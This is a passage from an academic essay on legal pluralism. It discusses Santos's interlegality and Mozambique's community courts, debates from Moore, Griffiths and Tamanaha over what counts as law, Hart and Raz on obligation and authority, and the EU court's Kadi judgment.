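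In *The Challenge of Inter-Legality*, Klabbers and Palombella use the hyphenated term "inter-legality" for a different purpose. They mean a way for judges to decide cases that involve several legal orders, and it stays within legal practice. Santos was describing everyone's experience, including that of people who have no contact with courts.

### Mozambique's community courts

Legal orders can also mix within a single institution. In *The Heterogeneous State and Legal Pluralism in Mozambique*, Santos (2006) uses the term "legal hybrid" for an institution or practice that combines different and often contradictory legal orders, creating new forms of legal meaning and action. His main example is Mozambique's community courts.

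The evidence comes from a study of Mozambique's justice system between 1996 and 2002, which Santos directed with João Carlos Trindade, a judge of the country's Supreme Court. Their team studied 34 community courts and 23 traditional authorities, such as hereditary chiefs, in six of the country's 11 provinces. They attended hearings, read records where there were any, and interviewed 60 community judges, the 23 traditional authorities and 72 other local leaders.

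Mozambique became independent from Portugal in 1975 and went through socialist revolution, civil war and a turn to capitalism and multiparty elections within twenty years. Each new regime tried to dismantle what the previous one had built. Santos compares the result to a palimpsest, a manuscript whose older text still shows through the newer writing. The official law also has such layers. Mozambique kept the Portuguese penal code of 1886 until 2014 and the criminal procedure code of 1932 until 2019, although its first government had promised a complete break with colonial rule (Lorizzo, Nhantumbo and Sigauque 2025, *Comparative study and findings on the impact of criminal, security and other exceptional laws*).

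In the revolutionary period, that government, led by the Frelimo party, set up popular courts in which ordinary people would settle local problems and help to create a new, socialist law. By 1992, Frelimo had given up socialism, and the authorities wanted to remove these courts from the state. Law 4/92 replaced them with community courts, which were to decide minor disputes with "impartiality, good sense and equity". Since the community courts did not decide according to law, they remained outside the judicial system, and nobody could appeal their decisions to an official court. Another law was supposed to define their powers before they began work, but parliament had not passed it when Santos wrote.

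Law 4/92 also allowed the judges of the old popular courts to stay until the first elections for the new posts. No elections took place, so they stayed. Over the years some died or moved away, and others resigned, partly because they felt the government had abandoned them. Neighbourhood bodies or Frelimo itself then chose the replacements, and almost all the judges the team interviewed belonged to the party. In the northern town of Mocímboa da Praia, judges who supported Renamo, the main opposition party, set up a rival community court.

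Only six of the 34 courts had their own premises. Eight met in the open air and had to stop when it rained, 18 used space provided by the local party, a school or some other public body, and two met at the presiding judge's house. Some judges hurried the parties along because other people needed the room. Ten courts lacked the three judges the law required for a hearing.

Most of the cases concerned family matters, followed by theft and violence, but the courts also dealt with debts, land, housing and accusations of witchcraft. Hearings were mainly oral and took place in the parties' own language, even though Portuguese is the language of official law. A few courts wrote everything down and borrowed the phrases of official justice. Santos thinks these formalities did not influence decisions and mainly served to give the courts more authority and distance from the parties. Nha Bia's formal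 style seems to have had much the same purpose.

The courts differed greatly in how they mixed the available legal orders. Some still put political loyalty first, as in the revolutionary period, while others had adapted to communities that mostly wanted to live in peace. Some tried to stay independent of the chiefs, and others asked the chiefs for help with family disputes or witchcraft. Courts could also turn to the national association of traditional doctors in witchcraft cases.

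Most community courts had no working relationship with the district courts, the lowest courts in the official system. But in Mueda, in the far north, the district court and the community courts jointly decided which sanctions to apply in different kinds of case. District judges sent family matters to community justice, and one of them told the team that such conflicts "are not for a judge to hear". The police often followed these informal arrangements when directing people to one institution or another. Griffiths would probably call the arrangements sovereignty rules, because they determined which institution handled which matters. They gave the community courts a regular place in a system from which the 1992 law had excluded them.

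The chiefs had a similar history. Frelimo abolished their powers after independence because it regarded chiefs as relics of colonialism. But it lacked the people to replace them everywhere, and some chiefs became judges in the popular courts, where they decided cases by traditional law and justified the decisions in revolutionary language. During the civil war, each side held part of one chief's territory in Mafambisse. He continued to rule Renamo's part, while his younger brother, a local political leader, represented traditional authority in the government's part. In 2000 the government recognised chiefs again, along with neighbourhood secretaries and other local leaders. It gave them uniforms and paid them for helping to collect taxes, much as the Portuguese had done.

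This is stronger evidence of mixing than the factory example, because the researchers saw real courts at work. But nobody had reliable figures for the number of community courts or the cases they heard, so the 34 may not be typical. The interviews were with judges, chiefs and other leaders, so we learn little about the people who brought the disputes. We can see that the institution was a hybrid, but it is much less clear whether a woman who brought a family quarrel to it felt that she was dealing with several legal orders or simply with some respected people.

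The community courts are still part of Mozambican policy. After Mozambique revised its constitution in November 2004, the Centro de Formação Jurídica e Judiciária, a Mozambican legal training centre, and the Centro de Estudos Sociais, a research centre at the University of Coimbra in Portugal, drafted a new justice law and examined how the community courts could take part in the justice system. The proposal was closely linked to the earlier research, since the Coimbra centre had been one of that research's two bases and Trindade, who co-directed the research, headed the training centre. In July 2025, the news agency AIM's report *Presidente da República condena justiça pelas próprias mãos* (2025) quoted Adelino Muchanga, the president of the Supreme Court, as planning to establish community courts in urban areas to widen access to justice.

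### What the map metaphor explains

Santos admits that his cartography does not explain why people choose one scale, projection or set of signs over another, and that it may therefore seem formalistic. This is a large concession, because calling the multinational's indifference in the factory example small-scale describes it without explaining it. The company can ignore the dispute because another factory can make the part. If the Portuguese factory were its only supplier, the head office would soon take an interest in the foreman and the machinist, although the contract and its scale would be the same. The company's bargaining position therefore explains its indifference.

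Much the same applies to Mozambique. The community courts combined revolutionary and traditional justice because the old judges kept their posts, the government provided almost nothing, and people still respected the chiefs. We can explain this mix without Santos's map metaphor. "Palimpsest" is a memorable name for the result, but we can't use it to predict which older layer of law will show through in which court.

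The map metaphor is more useful when a disagreement persists even though nobody gains from it. Santos insists that conflicts between legal orders involve more than conflicting interests. The best support comes from the Dutch doctors whom Griffiths heard discussing the death of a newborn. They called what they had done pain relief, although the legal description would probably have served them better. Their profession had taught them to divide up the events differently than criminal lawyers would, which is what Santos means by a difference between legal maps.

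Yet the comparison with maps can mislead in one respect. Officials who act on a description of custom can change the custom, whereas a chart does not change the coast it shows. The Dutch administrators used Pospisil's book as a map of Kapauku rules, and by enforcing those rules they altered what the book described. Santos knows that law and society shape each other, but his metaphor makes this easy to forget.

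It may be fairer to judge the metaphor as a set of questions than as a theory. Shahar and Yefet (2023), in *Rethinking the Rethinking of Legal Pluralism*, argue that much of the dissatisfaction with legal pluralism comes from mistaking it for a theory and expecting too much from it. In a later summary of his argument, Santos (2020), in *Law*, presents the analysis as an aid for people in particular struggles, who need to know the limits and possibilities of their setting. They can ask which details a legal order leaves out, what kind of problem it was built around, and in what language its judges expect to hear a claim, as the squatters' lawyers in Recife needed to do.

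Sara Araújo, who did research in Mozambique between 2003 and 2010, draws a political conclusion from the same metaphor. Araújo (2024) argues in *Legal pluralism as co-presence* that because all maps distort, the real problem is recognising only one of them. Her fieldwork in the centre of Maputo, the capital, convinced her that legal pluralism in practice is a hybrid that fits neither the categories of official recognition nor those of academic theory. An official who relied on the 1992 law alone would have expected elected judges, sitting at least three to a case, in courts separate from the official system. In Mueda, that official would have missed the agreement with the district court, which was the best guide to where a family quarrel would end up.

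## Whether the orders can be told apart and called law

The normative orders in Mueda are hard to count because it is unclear where one ends and another begins. The agreement between the district court and the community courts might belong to state law or to community justice, or it might be a third order. It is also unclear whether every order should be called law. The community courts stood outside the official judicial system, so a lawyer and an anthropologist could disagree about whether they dealt in law. Where an order ends and whether to call it law are separate questions, and a researcher can answer either one without answering the other.

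### Where a social field ends

Moore identifies a field by its capacity to make rules and get people to comply with them, and Woodman found several difficulties with this. Often fewer people make the rules than follow them, and sometimes the makers do not follow them. One group may comply with rules from two different sources. Rules made by a single body may also have different followers, with some people complying with one rule, fewer with another, and some of these people plus a few outsiders with a third. If the rule-makers also come and go, the field may have "ragged, vague or undiscoverable edges".

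In the New York dress trade, the contract on hours, the custom of giving presents and the understanding about late payment each involved different people, so the edges of the field depend on which rule we start from. The factor who lent a jobber money for cloth might wait months for his money, as the contractor did, but he seems to have had no part in the presents. We would therefore include him if we started from credit but not if we started from gifts.

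Moore could reply that she offered the field as a way of choosing what to study. She wanted a setting small enough for an anthropologist to observe, in a city as well as a village, and a definition that would make the researcher look at the setting's connections with the larger society. Vague boundaries do little harm here, because researchers can set them to suit their question. In 1988 Merry called Moore's idea the most enduring and widely used conception of plural legal orders. She valued how little it assumes. It does not tie rules to a single social group, and it leaves open where the rules came from and which order influences which.

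This reply is good enough for explaining why a contractor waits for his money, but it does not help a researcher count legal orders. Griffiths held that legal pluralism exists where people act under more than one legal order, and he identified each order with the self-regulation of a field. If one researcher treats jobbers and contractors as a single field and another treats them as two, the second will find an additional legal order in the same behaviour.

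State law is not clearly a single, distinct system either. Woodman draws on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who argued that judges rely on social and political standards not found in legislation or precedent. If so, no clear line separates state law from the morality around it. Woodman also doubts that common-law countries have rules that always settle whether a statute or a precedent prevails. He concludes that "systems of law do not exist", and that legal pluralism is present everywhere in varying degrees.

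The German legal anthropologist Franz von Benda-Beckmann (2002), in *Who's Afraid of Legal Pluralism?*, objects that this sets too high a standard for a system. The word "system" can mean a body of rules that people treat as a whole, whether or not the rules are consistent. In this sense Islamic law and state law exist wherever people name them, teach them and argue from them. He calls rules that belong to no named body "unnamed law". The objection seems right for orders with names, but it is less useful for the dress trade, where friendship was the only name for much of what people owed each other.

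### Whether interlegality dissolves the fields

Santos appears to make the boundary problem worse, because if orders mix in people's minds, an observer may find no separate orders to identify. He answers that the fragmentation of law follows rules of scale, projection and symbolisation, so an observer could recognise the factory code in a mixed dispute by its detail and its focus on discipline. However, if any legal order can use any scale, as Llorca argues, scale alone cannot identify an order. Style cannot identify one either, since Nha Bia used two styles in the same court.

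The legal scholar Peter Fitzpatrick, whose work Merry summarises, holds that state law and social fields partly constitute each other. For example, the state shapes the family and its rules, and the family shapes the state. State law also depends on prisons as its last means of enforcement, although no prison could run on the law's principles of freedom and equality. But the prison example also shows that two things can depend on each other and still be different.

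Research in West Sumatra, Indonesia, gives better evidence on whether people can tell orders apart. The Minangkabau live under state law, Islamic law and *adat*, their own custom, which traces descent through women. Von Benda-Beckmann describes four ways people there argue over an inheritance. Sometimes both sides rely on adat, and sometimes one side uses adat against the other's Islamic rules. In other disputes, they settle some aspects by adat and others by Islamic law. Some people also say that adat and Islam are the same, though they know that the courts and their neighbours see a difference. He does not report how common each way was, but the same population can evidently separate the two orders in one dispute and merge them in another.

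Minangkabau fathers mixed the orders more thoroughly when they made wills. Under older adat, a man's property went to his relatives in the female line, but many fathers wanted their children to have it. Islamic law recommended making a will, but only for up to a third of the property and not for heirs who already receive a share under the Koran. Since the 1930s, state courts had accepted wills as part of a "new" adat. A father could therefore make a will partly because Islam encouraged it, in a form that Islamic scholars would have rejected, and expect a state court to uphold it as custom.

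The two accounts are compatible because Moore's fields consist of people who can put pressure on one another, while Santos's legal spaces consist of rules and the meanings people give them. Although the father's will combined three bodies of rules, a researcher could still ask which relatives might make trouble for the children and who could stop them. However, interlegality undermines Griffiths's further assumption that each field has one legal order of its own. It also supports the legal anthropologist Simon Roberts's warning in *Against Legal Pluralism* that people may not experience the norms available to them as separate fields. Observers use the field as a unit of analysis, but they should not assume that the people inside it think in those terms.

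### Griffiths's definition of law and Moore's caution

In 1986 Griffiths used Moore's concept to define law itself, not just to find rules. He defined law as "the self-regulation of a semi-autonomous social field". Because a field also regulates itself through manners, morals and fashion, this definition implies that all social control is "more or less legal", which Griffiths accepted.

Moore had not taken this step. In *A Reconstruction of Transnational Legal Pluralism and Law's Foundations*, the legal theorist Brian Tamanaha (2021) notes that she proposed the word "reglementation" instead, since moral norms, reciprocity, the fear of losing future benefits and the threat of ostracism all support the rules of a field. She granted that binding rules at every level have something in common, but thought it could be important to distinguish the sources of the rules and the sources of effective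 pressure to follow them. Someone who called both the statutes and the customs of the dress trade "law" could easily miss that the legislature made some of the rules while the trade itself supplied the pressure to obey them.

Some pluralists saw such distinctions as a return to legal centralism. Croce and Goldoni (2015), in *A sense of self-suspicion*, read them as a caution about method. They suggest that Moore and Merry feared theorists would use a preset list of features to decide which normative orders were legal, regardless of the history and culture of the people concerned. This is the more plausible reading of Moore, who spent much of her career studying rules outside the state.

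Merry worried that the word "law" had lost its limits. "Where do we stop speaking of law and find ourselves simply describing social life?" she asked. She thought it confusing to call every kind of ordering law, and essential to distinguish state law, because it exercises the state's coercive power and monopolises the symbolic power of the state's authority. Woodman calls this a tautology, since it amounts to saying that only state law has the power of the state. But Merry's point is also factual, because a state court can seize a house or send someone to prison, and people who know this may bargain differently even if nobody sues.

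### Tamanaha's attack of 1993

Tamanaha used this worry to attack the concept of legal pluralism in a 1993 article, *The Folly of the "Social Scientific" Concept of Legal Pluralism*. As Woodman reports it, he argued that a rule of state law exists because the state's institutions identify and enforce it, whereas a social norm exists as part of the life of a group. He also argued that once a definition of law includes rules from outside the state, it tends to expand until it includes all social control, and nobody can then say what legal pluralism is a plurality of. He called this the "Malinowski problem", which is a little unfair to Malinowski, who had excluded the rules of games and magic from law. Tamanaha concluded that scholars should use the word "law" only for state law.

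Woodman answers that state law and other orders both have rules that work to some extent and accepted ways of arguing about what those rules require. Lawyers write mainly about the arguments and social scientists mainly about conduct, so the two kinds of order look more different in the literature than they are. He once suggested a strict distinction himself, and credits Tamanaha's article with helping him see that this was a mistake.

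Woodman accepts that the concept of law expands to cover all social control. He argues that if no factual line divides law from other social control, inventing one would be unscientific. Law then runs on a continuum from the clearest state law to the vaguest informal control, and researchers can still mark out their own topics within it. This position is consistent, but it makes "law" mean little more than "social control".

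Griffiths eventually reached the same conclusion. In a 2006 essay that Tamanaha quotes, he wrote that sociologists building theories would do better to abandon the word "law", and that "legal pluralism" should become "normative pluralism" or "pluralism in social control". He cited two of Tamanaha's articles among the works that had persuaded him. The retraction affected few of his findings, because his account of the social working of rules does not require an understanding among four doctors in an intensive care unit to be law.

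### A lawyer's word for other people's rules

Roberts objects less to the vagueness of the word "law" than to its origin. He calls legal pluralism a creature of the law school. Our idea of law developed with secular government in Europe and later with colonial rule, so scholars who call other people's arrangements law are telling them what those arrangements are. He recommends the anthropologist Paul Bohannan's distinction between a "folk system", the categories people use for their own lives, and an "analytical system", which an observer constructs for comparison. Bohannan thought the chief danger for anthropologists was mistaking their own society's folk system for an analytical one. Roberts would therefore start with the terms people use themselves and make clear where the observer's terms begin.

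Von Benda-Beckmann agrees that comparison needs analytical concepts but thinks that law can be one of them. For him, law consists of conceptions that people treat as existing independently of whoever produced them, and that somebody asserts are valid for a category of people or a territory. These include conceptions of how things are as well as how they ought to be. For example, two legal orders may punish killing in the same way but differ on whether a death by witchcraft is a killing.

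He then lists ways in which laws can differ, including how far specialists control knowledge of the law, whether it is written, how strictly it binds, what is supposed to justify it and for whom it claims to be valid. He uses this list to answer the complaint that a broad concept of law hides the differences between orders, since two orders can both be law and differ in all these respects. His definition also seems narrower than Griffiths's. The contractor and the union agent treated their presents as a matter of friendship, so it is doubtful that anyone asserted a valid rule about them.

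He adds that definitions tied to the state tend to be circular, because under them rules are legal if a legal institution issues them, and an institution is legal if it issues legal rules. But he does not expect everyone to adopt his concept. A judge has to pick out "the" law to justify a decision, and cannot apply legal pluralism. As for the law school, he replies that most legal academics do not use the idea.

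The German legal theorist Gunther Teubner looked for the boundary in how people communicate. In a 1992 article that Roberts quotes, he defines legal pluralism as a multiplicity of communicative processes that observe social action "under the binary code of legal/illegal". He says the state is not alone in using this code. A religious tribunal that declares a divorce unlawful presumably uses it, while a rancher who calls a neighbour a bad apple does not.

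Roberts doubts that the test works. Every set of norms distinguishes what people approve of from what they disapprove of, and it is hard to say how "illegal" differs from strong disapproval. He asks whether the Arusha of Tanzania, whose disputes the anthropologist Philip Gulliver studied, could be said to use the code. He also rejects Teubner's view that each system is closed to norms from outside and merely reacts to them as "noise". Roberts points out that local speech in the local courts of former colonies contains scraps of biblical and legal language. Santos heard something similar in Cape Verde and Recife. This counts against any theory in which nothing normative crosses from one order to another.

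### Law as whatever people call law

Tamanaha later gave up the claim that only state law is law, but he did not return to a general definition. He now holds that law is whatever people collectively recognise as law, or by an equivalent word in another language. State law, international law, Jewish law, sharia and Indonesian adat qualify, while the internal rules of Harvard University do not. He thinks general definitions always include too much. Defining law by its function of keeping order would include families and people queuing at a bar, and defining it by its institutional form would include sports leagues and criminal gangs.

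Von Benda-Beckmann objected to an earlier version of this view. He argued that what people call law is evidence for a researcher to analyse and cannot supply the categories for analysing it. A researcher who counts adat as a kind of law must already have some idea of what law is. Tamanaha concedes that the researcher needs a "rudimentary sense" of law, much as one needs some idea of a chair to find out what people call chairs.

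If Santos is right about how people learn to recognise law, their answers also partly reflect how well the state has taught them. Tamanaha's approach is a sound way to find out which orders count as law in a community, but it is poorly suited to finding out which rules people follow. In Shasta County, it would leave out the rule on stray cattle that nearly everyone kept.

### Philosophers on law outside the state

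Recent work in jurisprudence has brought philosophers and pluralists closer together. Fabra-Zamora (2022), in *The Conceptual Problems Arising from Legal Pluralism*, agrees that pluralists misread the leading philosophers as centralists. Hans Kelsen counted the norms of the ancient Babylonians and the Ashanti of West Africa as law because they threatened coercion against wrongdoers. Hart identified law by its officials and its "secondary rules", which govern how people identify, make and apply other rules, and both can exist without a state. Raz has recently accepted as law the rules of voluntary associations and even of neighbourhood gangs, which brings him close to the difficulty that Griffiths could not overcome.

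But Fabra-Zamora thinks the philosophers dismissed the pluralists too quickly. They usually treat the law of the modern state as the clear case and describe other kinds, such as indigenous or religious law, by what they lack in comparison. He identifies three unresolved disputes: whether all kinds of law share any features, whether law can be distinguished from other norms, and whether state law deserves a central place in the theory. Pluralists disagree among themselves about all three. Santos, for instance, answers "Why not?" when he considers why rival forms of ordering should be called law, though he also defines law by procedures and standards that can be used to decide disputes.

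Ralf Michaels proposes a different test, in which an order becomes law when another legal order recognises it. This works well for states, which routinely recognise each other's laws. Tamanaha objects that it makes the status of everyone else's law depend on the state. He cites Muslim marriages in Britain, more than half of which are not registered as civil marriages. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that an unregistered Islamic marriage was a "non-marriage" in state law. The Islamic Council of Europe has ruled that a civil divorce granted at the wife's request does not end an Islamic marriage. Since neither side recognises the other in these cases, Michaels's test would imply that neither is law in relation to the other, although a woman may have to satisfy both before she can remarry.

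### What depends on the label

The table applies the main definitions to two sets of rules.

| What counts as law | The neighbours' rule on stray cattle in Shasta County | Islamic marriage rules among Muslims in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Norms that state institutions identify and enforce | No | No |
| The self-regulation of a social field | Yes | Yes |
| Conceptions that people assert as valid for a group or territory | Probably | Yes |
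| Communication in terms of legal and illegal | Probably not | Probably |
| Whatever people collectively recognise as law | Probably not | Yes |
| An order that another legal order recognises as law | No | Not in relation to British state law |

The answers differ from row to row, but the ranchers and the married couples would behave the same way whichever definition a scholar chose. The label matters when someone with power uses it to decide a case, as happened in Australia. British colonists treated the country as a land without law. On that view, Aboriginal communities had no property rights, and the colonial government and settlers could take their land. The communities still lived by their own rules on property, injuries and marriage. In *Mabo v. Queensland* (1992), Australia's highest court accepted that customary law had given the original inhabitants rights in land that the state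 had to respect.

The judgment changed whether a state court would protect these communities' land against the government. That gave people a right they could bargain with and so, in Moore's terms, changed what they could require of others. It did not change which rules the communities had been following the year before, or who had enforced them. An anthropologist could have established both without using the word "law".

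A state can also stop recognising customary rules as law. A New Zealand statute of 1865 recognised Maori customary rights in land, but Tamanaha recounts that in 1877 the country's chief justice declared that "no such body of law existed". In both Australia and New Zealand, the courts that decided belonged to the state whose settlers had wanted the land. Croce and Goldoni fear that global legal pluralism has a similar weakness, because powerful legal orders may recognise each other and then decide who else can join. They ask whether organised South American peasants would ever count as legitimate players.

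Some groups can get the state to enforce their decisions even if the state does not recognize their rules as law. American courts enforce the decisions of a Beth Din, a Jewish religious tribunal, as they would any private arbitration that both sides had agreed to by contract. The tribunal and the believers who use it regard the decision as Jewish law. A person who wants to collect money awarded by the tribunal needs a valid arbitration agreement, but does not have to convince the judge that Jewish law counts as law.

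## What makes a rule binding when several orders apply

Suppose a Beth Din, a rabbinical court, orders a merchant to pay a former partner $10,000. He may pay because a state court would otherwise take the money, or because his congregation would shun him. Or he may pay because he thinks observant Jews should follow the Beth Din's decisions, even if no one would punish him for refusing. A friend who knew his reasons could still ask whether he ought to pay, for instance if one of the judges was the partner's cousin.

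People who call the award "binding" may mean that effective pressure backs it, that members of the group accept it as a standard, or that it deserves obedience. A rule can bind in all three senses, but where several orders apply, different rules may bind in different senses. Fabra-Zamora notes that in some countries customary rules guide a community's life while state rules exist only on paper, and that many indigenous communities prefer their own law to the state's. A community can prefer its own law and still obey the state's because the police are nearby.

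### Being obliged and having an obligation

When Moore calls a rule binding, she mostly means that people are under pressure to follow it. She could therefore treat legal and non-legal rules as equally effective, whoever applied the ultimate sanction. She writes that if the question is what makes rules binding, there is a case for studying both kinds together, as products of "common processes of coercion and inducement". A court or legislature can also turn a custom into law, and a social field "can make law its custom".

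This is a good way to explain conduct, but it would also cover a robbery. In *The Concept of Law*, the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart (1961) discusses a gunman who threatens to shoot a man unless he hands over his money. If the man complies, we would say that he "was obliged" to hand it over, but not that he "had an obligation" to. "Was obliged" mainly describes his beliefs and motives, because he expected serious harm and gave up the money to avoid it. An obligation does not depend on what the person expects. A man with a duty to report for military service still has that duty after he flees the country or bribes the police, even if nobody will ever punish him.

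Hart used this example against John Austin and others who thought that having an obligation means being likely to suffer for disobedience. If they were right, saying that the man who bribed the police still had a duty would be a contradiction, and it clearly is not. Hart's main objection is that people who live by a rule treat a breach as a justification for punishment as well as a sign that punishment may follow. He imagines an observer who watches a traffic signal and reports only that cars will probably stop when it turns red. The prediction is accurate but omits that drivers treat the red light as a reason to stop. Such an observer could learn enough about a group to live among its members without trouble, but could not describe their conduct in terms of rules.

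Hart called the drivers' attitude the "internal point of view". Shapiro (2006), in *What Is the Internal Point of View?*, explains that people who accept a rule this way intend to follow it, criticise others for breaking it, do not object to such criticism, and use words like "ought" and "wrong". They need not think the rule morally right. Hart allowed that people may accept rules out of long-term self-interest, habit or a wish to do as others do, and Shapiro adds that judges might apply the law only for the pay.

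Pressure still matters to Hart, who thinks that a rule imposes an obligation, unlike a rule of etiquette, when people put serious pressure on those who break it. They usually also consider the rule important to social life and recognise that it may conflict with what a person wants to do. The pressure may be only disapproval or shame, and officials need not take part. Hart and Moore therefore agree that rules can bind without the state's backing, but they differ over whether pressure is enough to make a rule binding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority*, sanctions in law normally reinforce duties rather than create them.

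### When a rule deserves obedience

A group may accept a rule that nobody should obey. In *The Problem of Authority*, the philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's, and answers with the "service conception" of authority. Himma's *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right to Tell Me What to Do* gives its main test as whether, and to what extent, following an authority's directives makes people more likely to do what they have good reason to do. The authority is justified to that extent.

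Raz, whom Himma quotes, also holds that a directive should replace some of a person's own reasons instead of being one more reason to weigh. An example with invented numbers shows why. Each week a contractor judges how late his cutters can work before they start making dangerous mistakes, and he is right in seven weeks out of ten. A safety inspector's limit would be right in nine. If he follows the limit only when he agrees with it, he does what he would have done anyway and is still right in seven. He benefits from the inspector's knowledge only if he also follows the limit when he disagrees.

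Raz adds that acting on the right reasons must be more important in the matter than deciding for oneself. A matchmaker might choose better husbands than most women choose for themselves, but that would not give him authority over whom they marry. Himma's title expresses a more basic objection, that knowing better than someone else does not give a person the right to issue orders. The objection seems less damaging to rules that protect people only if nearly everyone follows them, such as a limit on working hours.

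### Working hours, gifts and land

During a rush, a dress contractor faced little pressure to keep to the hours in the union contract, because the agent who could enforce it chose not to. It is harder to tell whether people accepted the limit as a standard. Moore says the contractor and the agent both recognised the breaches as a business necessity, so presumably neither would have criticised the other for them. The workers kept quiet about the extra hours. They may have thought somebody would have good grounds to object, or may only have wanted the favours they received in return. Outside the shop, the contract was legally binding, so a lawyer could correctly say the contractor had an obligation even if nobody in the workroom would have said so.

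Whether the limit deserved obedience depends largely on what it did for the workers. A seamstress who refused to stay late might lose the contractor's goodwill, and a shop that kept to its hours might lose the order to one that did not. A limit that applied to every shop could protect both, which counts in its favour on Raz's test. But if Moore is right that nobody could have made a profit under the exact terms, strict obedience might have put the workers out of work. A limit with paid exceptions for rushes would probably have deserved more obedience than the actual one.

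Pressure made the gifts to the production man binding, since a contractor who stopped giving them could expect to lose orders. Under Hart's distinction, contractors who gave only because they feared losing work were obliged to give but did not accept an obligation. If they also thought that a colleague who dropped a production man after years of orders had behaved badly, that would suggest they did accept one. The production manager who told Uzzi that favours should be returned was using the language of obligation, but about favours between firms.

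Even if every contractor accepted the custom, it would be hard to justify. The production man distributed his employer's orders and kept the presents himself. The jobber may have received worse workmanship, and a contractor who sewed well but could not afford the presents may have lost work. Since no authority issued the custom, Raz's test applies only loosely, but following the custom seems unlikely to help anyone in the trade make better decisions about who should sew a dress.

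On Kilimanjaro, custom required a father to provide land and a son to defer to him. Moore says the elders' disapproval of a son's choice of wife could lead to serious trouble. She mentions no comparable penalty for a father who withheld the land. The pressure to comply therefore bound the son much more tightly than the father, even if both accepted the custom.

Many people probably did accept the rule, since the Chagga often expressed values such as "Kinsmen should help each other". Moore points out that these values also reflected people's economic interests in one another's property. On Hart's account, people can accept a rule out of self-interest, so these interests do not show that the acceptance was insincere.

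A son might well have had reason to follow his father's advice on farming, boundaries or old quarrels with the neighbours, which an older man would often understand better. Raz would leave a decision like marriage to the person concerned. The father was also a poor judge of how much land to hand over, because he could no longer use any plot he gave to a son.

### Why effectiveness does not settle what someone ought to do

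A researcher could interview every contractor in New York, establish that those who gave no presents went out of business, and still not know whether a contractor ought to give them. The interviews would support the conclusion that a contractor has to give presents if he wants to stay in the trade. Whether he should give them in order to stay, or tell the jobber what the production man is doing, depends on what he owes to the jobber, his workers and his family, which evidence about penalties cannot establish.

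Evidence of acceptance has the same limitation. It can show that people in the trade think a contractor ought to give presents, but they may be wrong. Some may accept the custom without thinking it is right. Shapiro quotes Hart as saying that people can accept rules they realise are morally objectionable.

Effectiveness is still relevant to the decision. A contractor needs to know what he would lose by refusing and whether his workers would lose their jobs. People can also have a reason to follow a rule because others follow it. In a country where everyone drives on the left, a driver ought to keep left because driving on the right would endanger people, even though a rule of driving on the right would have worked equally well. If everyone in a workshop ignores the guard on a cutting machine, a new worker has no similar reason to ignore it.

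### Who makes the rules and who bears their cost

The customs of the dress trade favoured the people who controlled work and money. On Kilimanjaro, Moore writes, certain older men had the power to "seal the fate of many of the younger ones". The order in which men received their meat at every slaughter reminded everyone of their rank.

Hart thought that in a society with only unofficial rules, those who rejected them had to be a minority, or they would have too little pressure to fear. But he assumed that people were roughly equal in physical strength. Where a few men control the land or the orders, they can punish the rest one at a time, so a custom may survive even if most people under it reject it. High compliance is therefore weak evidence that people agree with a rule.

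Unofficial rules are also hard to change deliberately, as Hart points out, because nobody has the power to repeal them. A young Chagga man who resented the custom had no procedure for amending it, and by the time he had any influence over it, he might well be a father with land of his own to protect.

A legal right would not necessarily have solved his problem. If a statute had let sons sue for land, fathers would still have controlled the school fees, and a son would still have needed his kinsmen as witnesses. Moore similarly argued that people who gain formal equality of opportunity through civil rights legislation in the United States often remain at a disadvantage to those who have long held a strong social position.

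According to Nickel's *Interlegalidad* (2015), Santos's greatest concern was to empower the powerless. An indigenous people, for example, might use its own concept of collective property or an argument from international law against its government. But Santos warned that unofficial orders can be oppressive and that legal pluralism is not good in itself.

Nickel recounts an extreme example from Teubner, in which a local mafia guarantees shopkeepers protection in return for regular payments. The state considers this illegal, but Teubner counts the mafia's rules as part of legal pluralism as long as the mafia uses the language of legal and illegal. The shopkeepers are much like the man facing Hart's gunman, except that they have to pay every month. They may pay promptly for decades, and some may come to think badly of a neighbour who pays late, but neither gives the mafia a right to the money.

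### Inter-legality as a method for judges

A judge may have to choose between two legally valid rules. Within a single legal system, Hart's "rule of recognition" often settles the choice. Officials use this rule to identify the law, and it can rank sources, for instance by placing statutes above custom. But two separate legal orders may have no ranking that officials in both accept.

In their introduction to *The Challenge of Inter-Legality*, Klabbers and Palombella (2019) set three conditions for inter-legality. The norms must come from different systems, each must be valid within its own system, and all must in principle apply to the same facts. When these conditions are met, they propose that the judge start from the case and identify every norm that bears on it, instead of consulting one legal order and excluding the rest. The judge then looks for the outcome that best takes account of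 the reasons and claims on all sides.

In an earlier draft of the introduction, Klabbers and Palombella write that supremacy "has to be earned". A legal order does not prevail merely because its officials claim that it ranks highest. They hold that judges must resolve the conflict through positive law, meaning law that people have made or established, rather than by imposing a personal theory of justice or brokering a political compromise. The solution may come from more than one legal order.

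Klabbers and Palombella also contrast their method with forum-shopping, seeking the jurisdiction most likely to favour one's claim. They think Santos had something like forum-shopping in mind when he coined the term "interlegality". If courts everywhere considered all the relevant norms, litigants would gain less by choosing among courts.

### The Kadi judgment

In October 2001, a committee of the UN Security Council put Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people it linked to Osama bin Laden's network. UN member states had to freeze the assets of everyone on the list, and the European Union passed a regulation to do so. Kadi had no hearing, did not see the evidence against him and could not challenge the listing before any UN court, so he challenged the regulation in the EU's courts. A foundation based in Sweden did the same.

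Klabbers and Palombella argue in their draft that the court could not do justice to every consideration by following one order:

| Law the court might have followed | What it would have sacrificed |
|---|---|
| The Security Council's decisions | Human rights |
| Swedish law | Sweden's obligations to the EU |
| EU law | International law on peace and security, which many lawyers rank higher because of Article 103 of the UN Charter |

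A lower EU court had given priority to the UN in 2005. The court held that it could review the Security Council's measures only against the most fundamental norms of international law, and it found no breach of them. On 3 September 2008, the EU's highest court overturned that judgment. It held that EU courts must test every EU measure against fundamental rights, even one that carries out a Security Council resolution. It found that the regulation violated Kadi's rights to a hearing, to effective judicial review and to property. The court annulled the regulation as it applied to him and the foundation, but left it in effect for up to three months so that the EU could correct the procedure.

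The words used to describe such a conflict can prejudge it. Klabbers and Palombella first say that Kadi had rights under EU law and that the Security Council interfered with them. They then say that he had obligations under UN law and that his EU rights interfered with those obligations. The first description favours human rights, and the second favours the UN's efforts to keep the peace. Klabbers and Palombella doubt that a precise and neutral description is available, so they want judges to be aware that any description favours one side.

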